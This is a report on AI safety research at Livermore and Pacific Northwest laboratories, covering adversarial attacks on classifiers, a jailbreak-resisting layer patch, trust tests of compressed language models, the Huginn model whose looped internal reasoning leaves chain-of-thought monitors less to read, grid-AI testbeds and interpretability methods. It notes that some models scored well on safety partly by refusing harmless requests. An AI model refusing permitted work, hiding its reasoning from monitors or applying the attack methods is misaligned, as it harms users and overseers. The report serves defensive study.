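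One paper used a second model to estimate the errors of the first, which showed which inputs mattered and helped detect distribution shift. Another described a way to generate altered training images so that, for example, a drone trained to watch forest fires might cope better with a snowy mountain. A third addressed poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, by having a "student" model learn from a "teacher" model only where the teacher was confident.

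Kailkhura explained the motivation by saying that a bad film recommendation briefly annoys a customer, while a model that misclassifies a radioactive material could get someone hurt. The laboratory calls applications of the second kind "high regret".

Much of the money for this work has come from LDRD. Kailkhura's *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning* summarizes a project to prove that existing models are robust and to train new models so that such proofs are possible. Suggested uses include automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the security of critical infrastructure. At least two later LDRD projects supported the group's work on robustness and on language models, so managers have backed the subject repeatedly.

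Kailkhura also leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area of Livermore's Data Science Institute, according to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*. The profile describes work with specialists in materials, energetics and biology on ways to evaluate and stress-test models. It mentions no staff or budget for the area, which may be closer to a network of people than a department.

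In spring 2024 the laboratory and the University of California held a one-day workshop on AI safety. LLNL (2024) reported that dozens of AI researchers attended, with representatives from DOE laboratories, universities and industry, and that policymakers joined the panels. The UCLCC, the University of California's centre in Livermore, hosted the event. Its photo caption names Pat Falcone, Livermore's deputy director for science and technology, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned that people could lose control of advanced AI.

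The workshop's stated aim was to align strategies for ensuring safe AI. AIwire covered it under a headline about the urgency of safety measures. A list of agreed actions is hard to find, so the event is better evidence of contacts between the laboratory and leading safety researchers than of a joint programme.

### How a tiny change can fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

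s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose the classifier labels a picture "horse" if the score s is positive. An attacker who may change every input value by at most ε can lower the score most by reducing each input with a positive weight by ε and increasing each input with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so together they lower it by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

Researchers often test this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values, so each photograph has 3,072 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72. An attack at the usual limit of ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale that computers use for colour, then lowers the score by about 0.96. A picture with a score of 0.5 would drop to −0.46 and lose its label, although a person might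 not notice any difference.

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If every weight has size 0.01 and the changes have random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only ε × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. The attack is about 55 times as strong because all 3,072 changes push in the same direction. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail against a deliberate attack.

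Over small distances, a neural network often behaves almost linearly, so the gradient of the error takes the place of the weights, as in the standard attack on the seismic classifier. Because the gradient changes as the picture changes, a strong attacker takes several small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and cuts back any change larger than ε.

Livermore's researchers have also used a light projector to fool an object detector connected to a camera, as Kailkhura describes in a 2023 talk, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*. The projected pattern made the detector miss a coffee cup or label it as scissors. Because the attackers needed no access to the detection system, the result is more relevant to surveillance than an attack on stored pictures.

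### Training against the worst case

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. It amounts to solving this problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's changes, L for the error and E for the average. The inner part finds the change that makes the error largest. The outer part finds the weights that make the average of these worst-case errors as small as possible.

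For a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1, the inner part can be solved exactly. The attack lowers the score for the correct label by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), as above. Adversarial training therefore rewards a classifier for separating the classes by a wide margin and for keeping its weights small, since larger weights let the attack lower the score more.

Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a neural network with a reasonable amount of computation. Developers instead run an attack of perhaps ten steps on every training picture, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. The attack may miss the worst change, and a model may learn to resist that attack while remaining vulnerable to a better one. Kailkhura noted in the talk that researchers had broken almost all defences that lacked proofs soon after they were published. Other defences try to clean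 or detect altered inputs, an approach that Los Alamos has studied.

The LDRD project worked on proofs because of this history. Its method replaces each curved function in the network with two straight lines, one always above it and one always below. Combining these lines through the network gives guaranteed bounds on the output for every input change up to ε. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case the bounds allow, no attack within that limit can succeed, however much computing power the attacker has.

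The proofs in Kailkhura's talk covered about 32 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 13 to 16 percent of pictures from ImageNet, a larger and harder collection. Some of the other pictures may also be safe, because the bounds are conservative. Kailkhura called the approach "foolproof AI", but the name fits the individual pictures with a proof much better than the whole classifier.

Proofs are more useful for small networks with precise requirements. A verification tool built on this method won an international competition in 2022 and did best on a benchmark for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Livermore's part was modest, as Kailkhura is one of nine authors on the underlying paper.

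### How far scale could take robustness

By 2024, ordinary classifiers labelled almost every unaltered CIFAR-10 picture correctly, but the best adversarially trained network labelled only 71 percent correctly under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger models and more data would close the gap. All four authors worked at Livermore, and LDRD funded the study.

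The team adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights). CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million synthetic ones per dataset. They also varied how closely the synthetic pictures resembled real ones. Altogether they trained 233 combinations of model and dataset and fitted equations to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, their main equation is:

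L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

L measures error on both normal and attacked pictures, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants the team estimated from the experiments. A larger model shrinks A/Nᵅ and more data shrinks B/Dᵝ, but neither affects E, the error that remains at unlimited scale. Poorer synthetic pictures raise both B and E.

The equations indicated that the previous leading method used too large a model and too little data. With the same computing budget, the team trained a model that was less than a third of the size and about 1 percentage point more robust. Their largest model correctly classified a record 73.71 percent of pictures altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures.

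The equations also predicted that robustness would level off at around 90 percent. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate is very uncertain because the team's largest training run used a little over 10²¹ calculations, about a billionth as many. It still suggests that solving the problem will require better methods as well as more computing.

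To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the best model. The people labelled about 64 percent of them correctly. Assuming perfect labels on the other 7,371 test pictures, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 percent, very close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's would be 85.31 percent.

The team judged 727 of the pictures "invalid" because the attack had changed what they showed. In 39 percent of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. One picture of a horse, for instance, now looked like a dog. The benchmark still counted "horse" as correct, so a model that answered "dog", as a person would, lost a point.

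Without the invalid pictures, the model scored 79.49 percent and the people 96.46 percent. Bad labels therefore explain some of the model's errors, but it still scored 17 percentage points below people. The human figures come from only three people, and the attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their scores further, so the close match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck.

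Researchers have not solved the problem since. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), which cites the Livermore study, still treats it as open. Livermore's point about invalid pictures has probably held up best of its results, because any robustness test must permit only changes that leave the correct answer the same.

### Measuring trust in language models

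In an article on the scaling laws, LLNL quotes Bartoldson on a different kind of attack, in which someone keeps rewording a request until a language model provides information useful for making a weapon. Text has no obvious equivalent of ε, and a language model can fail in more ways than an image classifier, so researchers first had to decide what to measure.

According to LLNL's *Evaluating Trust and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Kailkhura was Livermore's contributor to TrustLLM, a large collaborative study led by Lehigh University that reviewed more than 600 papers and tested 16 models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on about 30 public datasets. The team named eight dimensions of trustworthiness but built tests for only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The other two, transparency and accountability, were harder to measure.

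Most models refused to reveal private information when given a privacy policy to follow, but even the best model was only 65 percent accurate at recognizing stereotypes. Commercial models generally beat open ones. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review that summarizes the study, adds that models that were better at their tasks also tended to be more trustworthy. Some models had good safety scores partly because they also refused harmless requests, so a laboratory that chose a model by its safety score alone could get one that its scientists found useless.

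LLNL concluded that none of the 16 models was truly trustworthy by these tests. All 16 are now old, and current models would probably do much better on many of the same questions, so the scores are more dated than the list of dimensions.

Livermore had a larger role in a study of compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs faster on less hardware. Compression matters to a laboratory that wants to run models on its own computers instead of sending sensitive questions to a company. The group had already found, in work on image networks, that compression could affect robustness as well as accuracy, sometimes for the better.

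*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) had 15 authors, four of them from Livermore: Kelsey Lieberman, James Diffenderfer, Brian Bartoldson and Kailkhura. According to VITA-group's *Compressed Large Language Models*, a group at the University of Texas at Austin prepared the compressed models with Livermore's computing centre. The lead author was at a university, so this was a joint project rather than a Livermore one.

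The study used three main models, each with 13 billion parameters, and five compression methods. Three of the methods prune the model, which means setting some weights to zero, in this case two of every four. The other two use quantization, which keeps all the weights but stores each with less precision. A model of this size takes up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common starting point, and about 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

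The team then compared the original and compressed models on nine kinds of trustworthiness test. LLNL reports these main findings:

- Quantized models generally kept more of their trustworthiness than pruned ones.
- On some tests, 4-bit models did better than both 3-bit and 8-bit versions.
- Models compressed to the same degree could do well on ethics and fairness but badly on privacy.
- Beyond a certain point, further compression lowered the scores.

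Quantization may have the advantage because slightly rounding every weight disturbs a model less than deleting half the weights, but the scores alone cannot confirm this. A laboratory that tests a full-sized model and then deploys a compressed copy also needs to test the copy, and for more than accuracy.

Since the Livermore-backed study, other researchers have looked at further ways of shrinking models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examined low-rank compression, which approximates each large table of weights with the product of smaller ones, and described the trade-off between compression and trustworthiness as still underexplored.

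### Resisting jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025), on which Kailkhura worked with university partners, presents a defence that changes the model itself. A model that begins its reply to a harmful request with an agreeable word, such as "Sure", is likely to comply. The method searches for the layers that make such words more likely, brings out their harmful behaviour, and then alters these layers to reduce it. An LDRD project funded Kailkhura's part, and the National Science Foundation also supported the work.

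This is closer to research on frontier models than the work on image classifiers was, since it depends on finding which parts of a language model contribute to a behaviour. But it has much the same weakness as adversarial training, because a patch against known jailbreaks may not stop new ones. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will refuse every version of a harmful request.

### A model that reasons without writing

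Two of the same Livermore researchers, Bartoldson and Kailkhura, helped develop Huginn, a language model that does more of its reasoning internally. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. The project's leaders worked in Tübingen and at the University of Maryland, and the team trained Huginn on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer.

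An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers to choose each token, a word or piece of a word. To think for longer, it has to write out intermediate steps and then read them back. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Huginn can instead send its internal state through the same four layers again and again before it chooses a token:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

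Here e is the input after two preparatory layers, R is the repeated block of four layers, and s is the internal state, which starts as random numbers. After r loops, two final layers turn the state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the input goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

The team varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number later. Getting this to work was difficult. In one failed run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it performed no better with 32 loops than with one.

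The final model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Loops | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

The gains were larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved none with one loop and up to 42 percent with 32 loops. A model trained to use many loops may do badly when cut to one, so the team also trained a non-looping version on the same data. Early in training, the looped model solved about 10 percent of the problems and the non-looping version about 2 percent. This is better evidence that looping helps than the one-loop comparison, although the looped model also used far more computing.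 OLMo 2, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters and five times as much training data, solved about 66 percent.

Geiping and colleagues present it as an advantage that the model can reason in ways that are hard to put into words, but this is a problem for people who monitor AI systems. Developers can check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior, such as planning to cheat on a task. This works best when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing anything down. Looping lets a model do more of the work before it writes anything, so a monitor may see the conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it.

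*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which tests a related design, points out that written reasoning takes up more of the model's limited context as it gets longer, while extra loops take up none. Using loops instead saves memory but leaves less text for monitors to read.

Looped models can still be monitored. Huginn can write out its steps, as it did on some of the mathematics tests, and developers can record its internal state after every loop. Ordinary models also do a great deal of computation that never appears in words, and their explanations may not match how they reached their answers, as the Sandia trust calibration paper warned.

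Those records are hard to interpret, with 5,280 numbers per token after each loop. Geiping and colleagues measured how quickly the state settled for each token in an unsafe question and found that it settled especially slowly at the key part. A monitor could use this to see where the model did the most computation. But like a heatmap on a seismic signal, it would not show what the model was computing there. That would require mechanistic interpretability, and tools developed for ordinary models might need changes to work on looped ones.

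How much this matters depends on whether frontier model developers adopt the design. Geiping and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that it was not the dominant approach. Interest has continued, and *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) and *RecurTrace* (2026) cite the Huginn paper.

Developers can also save computing power by training ordinary models to write shorter chains of thought. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that this usually made a model worse on at least one of three measures of trustworthiness. The damage varied with the method, and one version stayed close to the original on all three. Shortening the written reasoning therefore does not have to make a model's behaviour worse, but it leaves a monitor with less to read.

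### Testing AI for the power grid

The Mjölnir AI Testbed is the clearest public example of Livermore putting this kind of research to use. The laboratory launched it in April 2026 with DOE's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response. The testbed evaluates AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Its intended users include electric utilities, grid operators, technology vendors and research institutions.

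Users upload a model and run a range of attacks on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. A utility choosing between two models that forecast electricity demand could run the same attacks on both and compare how much accuracy each lost. Without such a service, the utility might have only the vendors' accuracy figures, which would probably not cover deliberate attacks.

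The earlier research suggests that a model that withstands a set of known attacks may still fail against a better one, so the scores are safer for comparing models than for declaring one secure. It also suggests that the changes an attack is allowed to make should be realistic for a power grid. If an attack altered one voltage reading so that it contradicted all the nearby sensors, operators might catch it by other means. If it altered many readings consistently, the model might be unable to detect the attack. The department's announcement does not describe how the testbed sets these limits, and it includes no results.

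The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, Mjölnir's successor, in July. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir to language models and AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. It responds to a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, which usually vary only the model even though an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the system it operates in.

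Stormbreaker lets users change one or more of these components and measure the effect in a controlled experiment. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. For instance, an operator might learn that an agent handles a single faulty sensor well but makes mistakes when several fail at once. That would help the operator decide when a person should take over.

The same tests can show how useful a model would be to someone attacking the grid. That information helps defenders, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to keep some of the most informative results private.

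## Pacific Northwest's work on explanation and AI assurance

Staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) have studied explanations of AI models, partly because an analyst who suspects a secret nuclear programme has to defend that conclusion to officials. A classifier is of limited help with this if nobody can tell what its output was based on. A group of mathematicians at the laboratory has also examined what neural networks represent internally.

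### Who does the work

The laboratory launched the Center for AI @PNNL in December 2023 as a "virtual research hub" (PNNL, 2024) that coordinates AI work across the laboratory. The center's director, Court Corley, named AI assurance as a priority in an interview for FedScoop's *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI's worst side effects*. He said the laboratory had found "inherent biases and inherent security flaws" in nearly all AI systems.

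The Center may now put less emphasis on assurance. PNNL lists the Center's core activities as research, recruiting and training staff, advising AI projects, and partnerships, and does not mention assurance. According to PNNL (2026), Corley also co-leads ModCon, a Genesis Mission effort to build self-improving AI systems for scientific discovery. Assurance research continues elsewhere in the laboratory, and PNNL still describes work on the safety, security and interpretability of AI systems in real use.

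The Trusted and Responsible AI project built software for people who use models they may not have helped train. According to PNNL's *Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, analysts work with a model's inputs and outputs to examine its accountability, transparency, fairness and robustness. They might want to know whether it will work on new data or whether it makes the same mistakes as people, which a single accuracy score cannot show. PNNL lists publications for the project only from 2017 to 2021, so it may have ended, although the laboratory still promotes its CrossCheck tool for comparing models.

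One study on that list, *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, 2020), tested models that answer questions about a passage of text by altering characters, words and sentences in two standard datasets. Wu, a Johns Hopkins researcher who worked with Arendt and Volkova from the project, varied the amount of alteration and measured the models' error rates and confidence. Combining several models improved performance. The team also trained another model to predict which attacks would cause errors. An analyst reading badly scanned or translated documents would find a warning about a specific doubtful answer more useful than an average error rate.

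The laboratory's AI assurance researchers work in the AI and Data Analytics Division of its National Security Directorate. They study how models behave and what happens inside them, and engineers turn the results into tools for government missions.

### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to a model's output. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of the Livermore seismic classifier, for example, use gradients to do this. A simpler method is to hide parts of the input and see how the output changes.

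PNNL (2021) illustrates the need for explanation with the well-known case of a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method that Sandia has used, would expose this mistake. Divide a picture into n regions, and let v(S) be the classifier's probability of "wolf" when only the regions in the set S are visible and the rest are grey. The score of region i is:

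φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that excludes region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. In other words, the software uncovers the regions one at a time in every possible order, and a region's score is the average change in probability when that region is uncovered.

Suppose a picture has just two regions, the animal and the snow, and the classifier gives these invented probabilities:

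| Visible regions | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Animal only | 0.20 |
| Snow only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Uncovering the snow first raises the probability by 0.70, and uncovering it after the animal raises it by 0.74, so the snow's score is the average, 0.72. The animal's score is 0.12, the average of 0.10 and 0.14. The two scores add up to 0.84, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.94.

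The scores suggest that the classifier relies mainly on snow, which someone who saw only the answer "wolf, 94 percent" would have no reason to suspect. If it does, it should call a husky in snow a wolf, and anyone can test this.

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of regions grows. Twenty regions have more than a million combinations, so software usually tries only a sample. The grey patches may also produce odd results, because the classifier was not trained on pictures containing them.

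### What nonproliferation analysts need

A detector of nuclear activity can rely on background signals, just as the wolf classifier relied on snow. Some isotopes enter the air only after a nuclear explosion, so examples are extremely rare, while background signals are plentiful. Tom Grimes, a PNNL data scientist, said that networks trained with one background often identify the signal in ways that fail with another (PNNL, 2021). A test set recorded against the same background would not reveal the problem. Analysts cannot simply collect more examples, so checking what the network relied on is one of the few tests available.

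Explanations also matter after the model has given its answer. Angie Sheffield, who managed data science for NNSA's nonproliferation research office, said that national-security decision-makers "demand transparency" from the technology they use (PNNL, 2021). A bare probability gives them nothing to compare with other evidence. If an explanation identified the isotopes that triggered an alarm, an analyst could ask whether a hospital or a power reactor might have released them.

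Grimes has tried to stop networks from learning the background in the first place. Idaho National Laboratory's *DAM 2021 Bios Abstracts Booklet* (2024) lists a talk by Grimes and five PNNL colleagues on an improved domain adversarial neural network. In the standard design, the early layers turn the data into features. One branch uses these features to detect the signal, while another tries to identify which background the data came from. The early layers then learn to help the signal branch and defeat the background branch, by minimizing:

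L(signal) − λ L

Each L is the error of one branch, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the early layers to remove information about the background. If the background branch can only guess, the detector has little information about the background to rely on. But this works only for the kinds of background in the training data, and a new site may have a different kind. Grimes therefore argued that developers should train a network to use the right evidence and then verify that it does.

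Other PNNL researchers work with text. PNNL (2022) describes projects, involving former International Atomic Energy Agency inspector Benjamin Wilson, that aim to reduce the work of searching for signs of nuclear proliferation. One of the laboratory's models, NukeLM, sorts scientific abstracts into 60 disciplines, which could help analysts follow another country's nuclear research.

*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to estimate this model's uncertainty. The PNNL team first tuned the methods so that their confidence estimates were about equally well calibrated, then compared them on other measures.

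| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Ranking score | Time to sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 68.3% | 70.4% | 0.120 | 2.47 minutes |
| Hierarchical correlated belief matching | 67.3% | 79.5% | 0.479 | 1.47 minutes |
| Dropout | 68.7% | 83.3% | 0.266 | 216.75 minutes |

Coverage is how often the correct discipline was among those the method rated as plausible. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and compares the resulting predictions, had the best coverage but took almost 150 times as long as the hierarchical method. The team designed the hierarchical method to give similar probabilities to related disciplines, which presumably explains its higher ranking score. An answer split between nuclear physics and nuclear engineering is much more useful to an analyst than one split between nuclear physics and marine biology. All three versions put nearly a third of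 abstracts in the wrong discipline, so they are better suited to organizing an analyst's reading than to supporting an accusation.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

The main criticism of feature attribution is that an explanation can look right to an expert without showing how the model reached its answer. Anderson and colleagues give an example from Oak Ridge, where researchers used an image model to classify spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good model to focus on vertical stripes. A version trained only on everyday photographs sometimes focused on them, but in those cases it had classified the spectrogram as "curtains".

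In that case the heatmap may have been accurate, and the mistake was to assume that the model detected the same thing in the stripes as the experts did. A heatmap can also misrepresent which parts of an image the model used. *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2024), a study from PNNL and two universities, warns that people easily misinterpret such explanations and cites two earlier papers that tested them. In one, Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it out. The network's predictions stayed the same, but some methods gave different explanations. In the other, Ghorbani and colleagues made tiny changes to images that greatly altered the explanation but not the predicted label.

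Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which erased what it had learned, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmaps as before, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did change, so the criticism applies less to the seismic heatmaps than to some others.

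Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the choice of pictures could have affected these results. If one object dominates every picture, heatmaps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, even if the method responds to the network's weights. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method because of that test alone, but it gives no reason to trust the method. A better defence of attribution is that it suggests hypotheses with little effort, as long as someone then tests them. Similarly, the higher levels of Sandia's draft scale for explanations require developers to assess their explanations.

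### Comparing what networks have learned

Henry Kvinge, Davis Brown and colleagues at PNNL have studied the internal workings of neural networks. Much of their funding came from LDRD through the Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science initiative.

One of their main tools is model stitching, which Bansal and Nakkiran helped develop in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). Researchers run an input through the early layers of network A, pass the result through a simple connecting layer and feed it into the later layers of network B. If the combination works nearly as well as the original networks, A's early layers have produced information that B can use.

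The connecting layer is necessary because two networks can do the same calculation with different weights. For instance, doubling one neuron's output and halving the weights that read it changes nothing. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of this kind are possible for different network designs. For ReLU, a common function that sets negative numbers to zero, the rule is:

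ReLU(PDx) = PD ReLU(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, D multiplies each one by a positive number, and P changes their order. The team then stitched together small image classifiers, trained separately to about 91 percent accuracy, with a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points, so much of the difference between the networks was superficial. A less restricted connecting layer still did better, which showed that the neurons did not match one for one.

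Earlier researchers had found single neurons easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Godfrey and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared in networks without a ReLU at the point they examined, so explaining a network by labelling its neurons one by one may make sense only for some designs.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to language models. Other researchers had trained 100 copies of the model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test, but some relied on a shortcut, assuming that one sentence follows from another if both use the same words. Such a copy may conclude from "the dog chased the cat" that the cat chased the dog. Even the better copies got at most about half of such cases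 right.

Brown and colleagues took the ten copies that did best on the difficult cases and the ten that did worst, and compared all 190 pairs. This time they joined the copies without a connecting layer. Swapping early layers had almost no effect. When they joined the copies more than three-quarters of the way through, combining a better copy with a worse one clearly reduced accuracy, while combining two from the same group did not. The copies had apparently learned similar things in all but their last few layers.

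The team found this difference using only ordinary sentences. A laboratory could use the same method to learn that two models with equal scores work differently, before it pays for a difficult test set. It would still need some difficult cases to choose between them.

The team also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of two models' responses to the same inputs:

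CKA = ‖C_AB‖² / (‖C_AA‖ ‖C_BB‖)

C_AB is a table of how the features of models A and B vary together, C_AA and C_BB are the equivalent tables within each model, and the bars denote the size of each table. A higher score means more similar representations. In the Pythia family of language models, the 2.8-billion-parameter version had unusually low scores against the other large versions. Its architecture turned out to differ from the family's usual pattern, although published benchmark results had improved steadily with model size.

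Stitching results need careful interpretation, however. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that some small image networks worked well when joined at layers of very different depths. They suspected that the connecting layer was finding a new representation that happened to work instead of matching the old one. The BERT result is less open to this objection because the experiment used no connecting layer.

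### Fixing one fault and causing others

Once researchers find a fault, they may want to correct it without retraining the whole model. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Edit at your own risk*, tested what such edits do to robustness. One task was to improve a classifier that recognized vehicles on roads but did worse when they were on snow. The team edited two image classifiers and CLIP, a model that links images with text, and then tested them on blurred or otherwise altered pictures. For the original task, they measured:

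penalty = accuracy of the edited model − accuracy of the original model

Both accuracies are for the altered pictures, so a negative penalty means that the edit made the model less robust. The penalty was negative for all the editing methods. The corrected behaviour was also fragile. In another set of tasks, which used artificially restyled pictures such as mountains in autumn colours, the edited models did worse when the team corrupted the pictures with blur and similar effects.

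Edits that changed only a small part of the model generally did less damage. The team proposed retraining a single layer and then mixing the old weights W with the new weights W′:

(1 − α)W + αW′

Setting α to 0 keeps the original model, setting it to 1 applies the full edit, and values in between balance the two. For some layers this preserved more robustness than retraining the whole model, and for others less.

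The team did not test language models, but its results are a reason to be careful with methods like Livermore's patch against jailbreaks, which also alters selected layers. Developers should test a patched model on ordinary tasks and unusual inputs, as well as on the fault they set out to fix.

### Recovering a theorem from a network

Mathematics is a good place to test explanations because researchers can generate plenty of examples and compare what a network has learned with a proven theorem. He and colleagues did this with quivers, which are sets of points joined by arrows. An operation called mutation changes a quiver around a chosen point j:

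1. For every path i → j → k, add an arrow i → k.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches j.
3. Remove any pairs of arrows that now point in opposite directions between the same two points.

For example, mutating the chain i → j → k at j produces a loop of three arrows. Two quivers belong to the same class if a series of mutations turns one into the other, but it is generally hard to determine whether such a series exists.

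The team trained a small network to recognize six types of quivers, using examples with 6 to 10 points. The network classified 99.2 percent of 11-point quivers correctly. Accuracy fell to 89.1 percent at 20 points, and the team suspected that four layers were too few to recognize the longest loops.

Mathematicians had already proved that quivers of type D come in four subtypes, each with its own pattern of arrows. An attribution method highlighted these patterns, which suggested that the network had learned them. He and colleagues then found that a linear classifier could identify a quiver's subtype 99.7 percent of the time from the 32 numbers that the network's third layer produced for it, although the network's training labels did not include subtypes.

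They also removed the highlighted arrows from 32,066 type D quivers. If the network relied on the known patterns, it should then have classified them as type A. It did so for 46.5 percent, but it classified 44.4 percent as type E and still classified 8 percent as type D. The team thought the attributions might be inexact and that many of the altered quivers were unlike anything in the training data. This is the same difficulty as with the grey patches in the wolf picture, and it means the test only partly supports the explanation.

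The network was more useful on a related type, D̃, for which the team did not know of a similar description. Quivers that did not fit the obvious patterns formed two clusters in the network's third layer. Those in one cluster had a single central loop, and those in the other had two. This distinction helped the team formulate and prove a complete description of the type. They later learned that a mathematician had proved the result in 2011 in somewhat different language. Because they had reached it independently, it is still good evidence that the network's internal features were informative.

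In *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics*, Chau, Jenne and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into nine public datasets, some with up to 10 million examples. The aim is for mathematicians to learn something from the models, which high accuracy does not guarantee. One task involves mHeight, a number computed from the order of a list. Standard networks predicted it with 99.9 percent accuracy for lists of ten numbers, but always giving the most common answer would be right 94.2 percent of the time. Chau and colleagues left open whether the networks had learned the rule or some correlated shortcut.

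Other researchers have started to use the collection, including for experiments in *Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings* (2026). PNNL has also funded work on AI that writes programs. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) examines the use of OpenEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs through repeated variation and selection, to find bijections, which are exact one-to-one matchings between two sets. Stronger models may already have made the title's conclusion outdated. This research depends less on interpretability, because a mathematician can read the resulting program without knowing how the model produced it.

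### How near this comes to mechanistic interpretability

The quiver study comes closest to a mechanistic account. In it, He and colleagues found meaningful information inside a network and used it to make a conjecture that they could prove. But a linear classifier can find information that the network never uses, and the removal test changed the input instead of the network's internal workings. A mechanistic account would identify the parts of the network that detect a central loop, explain how they do it, and predict which quivers the network would misclassify if someone disabled those parts. This network would be a manageable one to try this on because it has only four layers of width 32.

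Stitching intervenes inside a network by swapping whole blocks of layers, so it can locate a difference but doesn't explain the computation behind it. The group's published experiments also used language models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues cautioned that larger models have qualitatively different features.

Public work by this group on the internals of language models is hard to find after 2023, but in April 2026 PNNL advertised for a *Senior Data Scientist III- AI Assurance Researcher* with experience in "manipulating the internal mechanics and behaviors of AI models". The researcher would lead work on explainable AI, adversarial machine learning and AI safety, run large experiments on supercomputers, and analyse the internal representations of large language and vision models. The listed salary started at $167,900.

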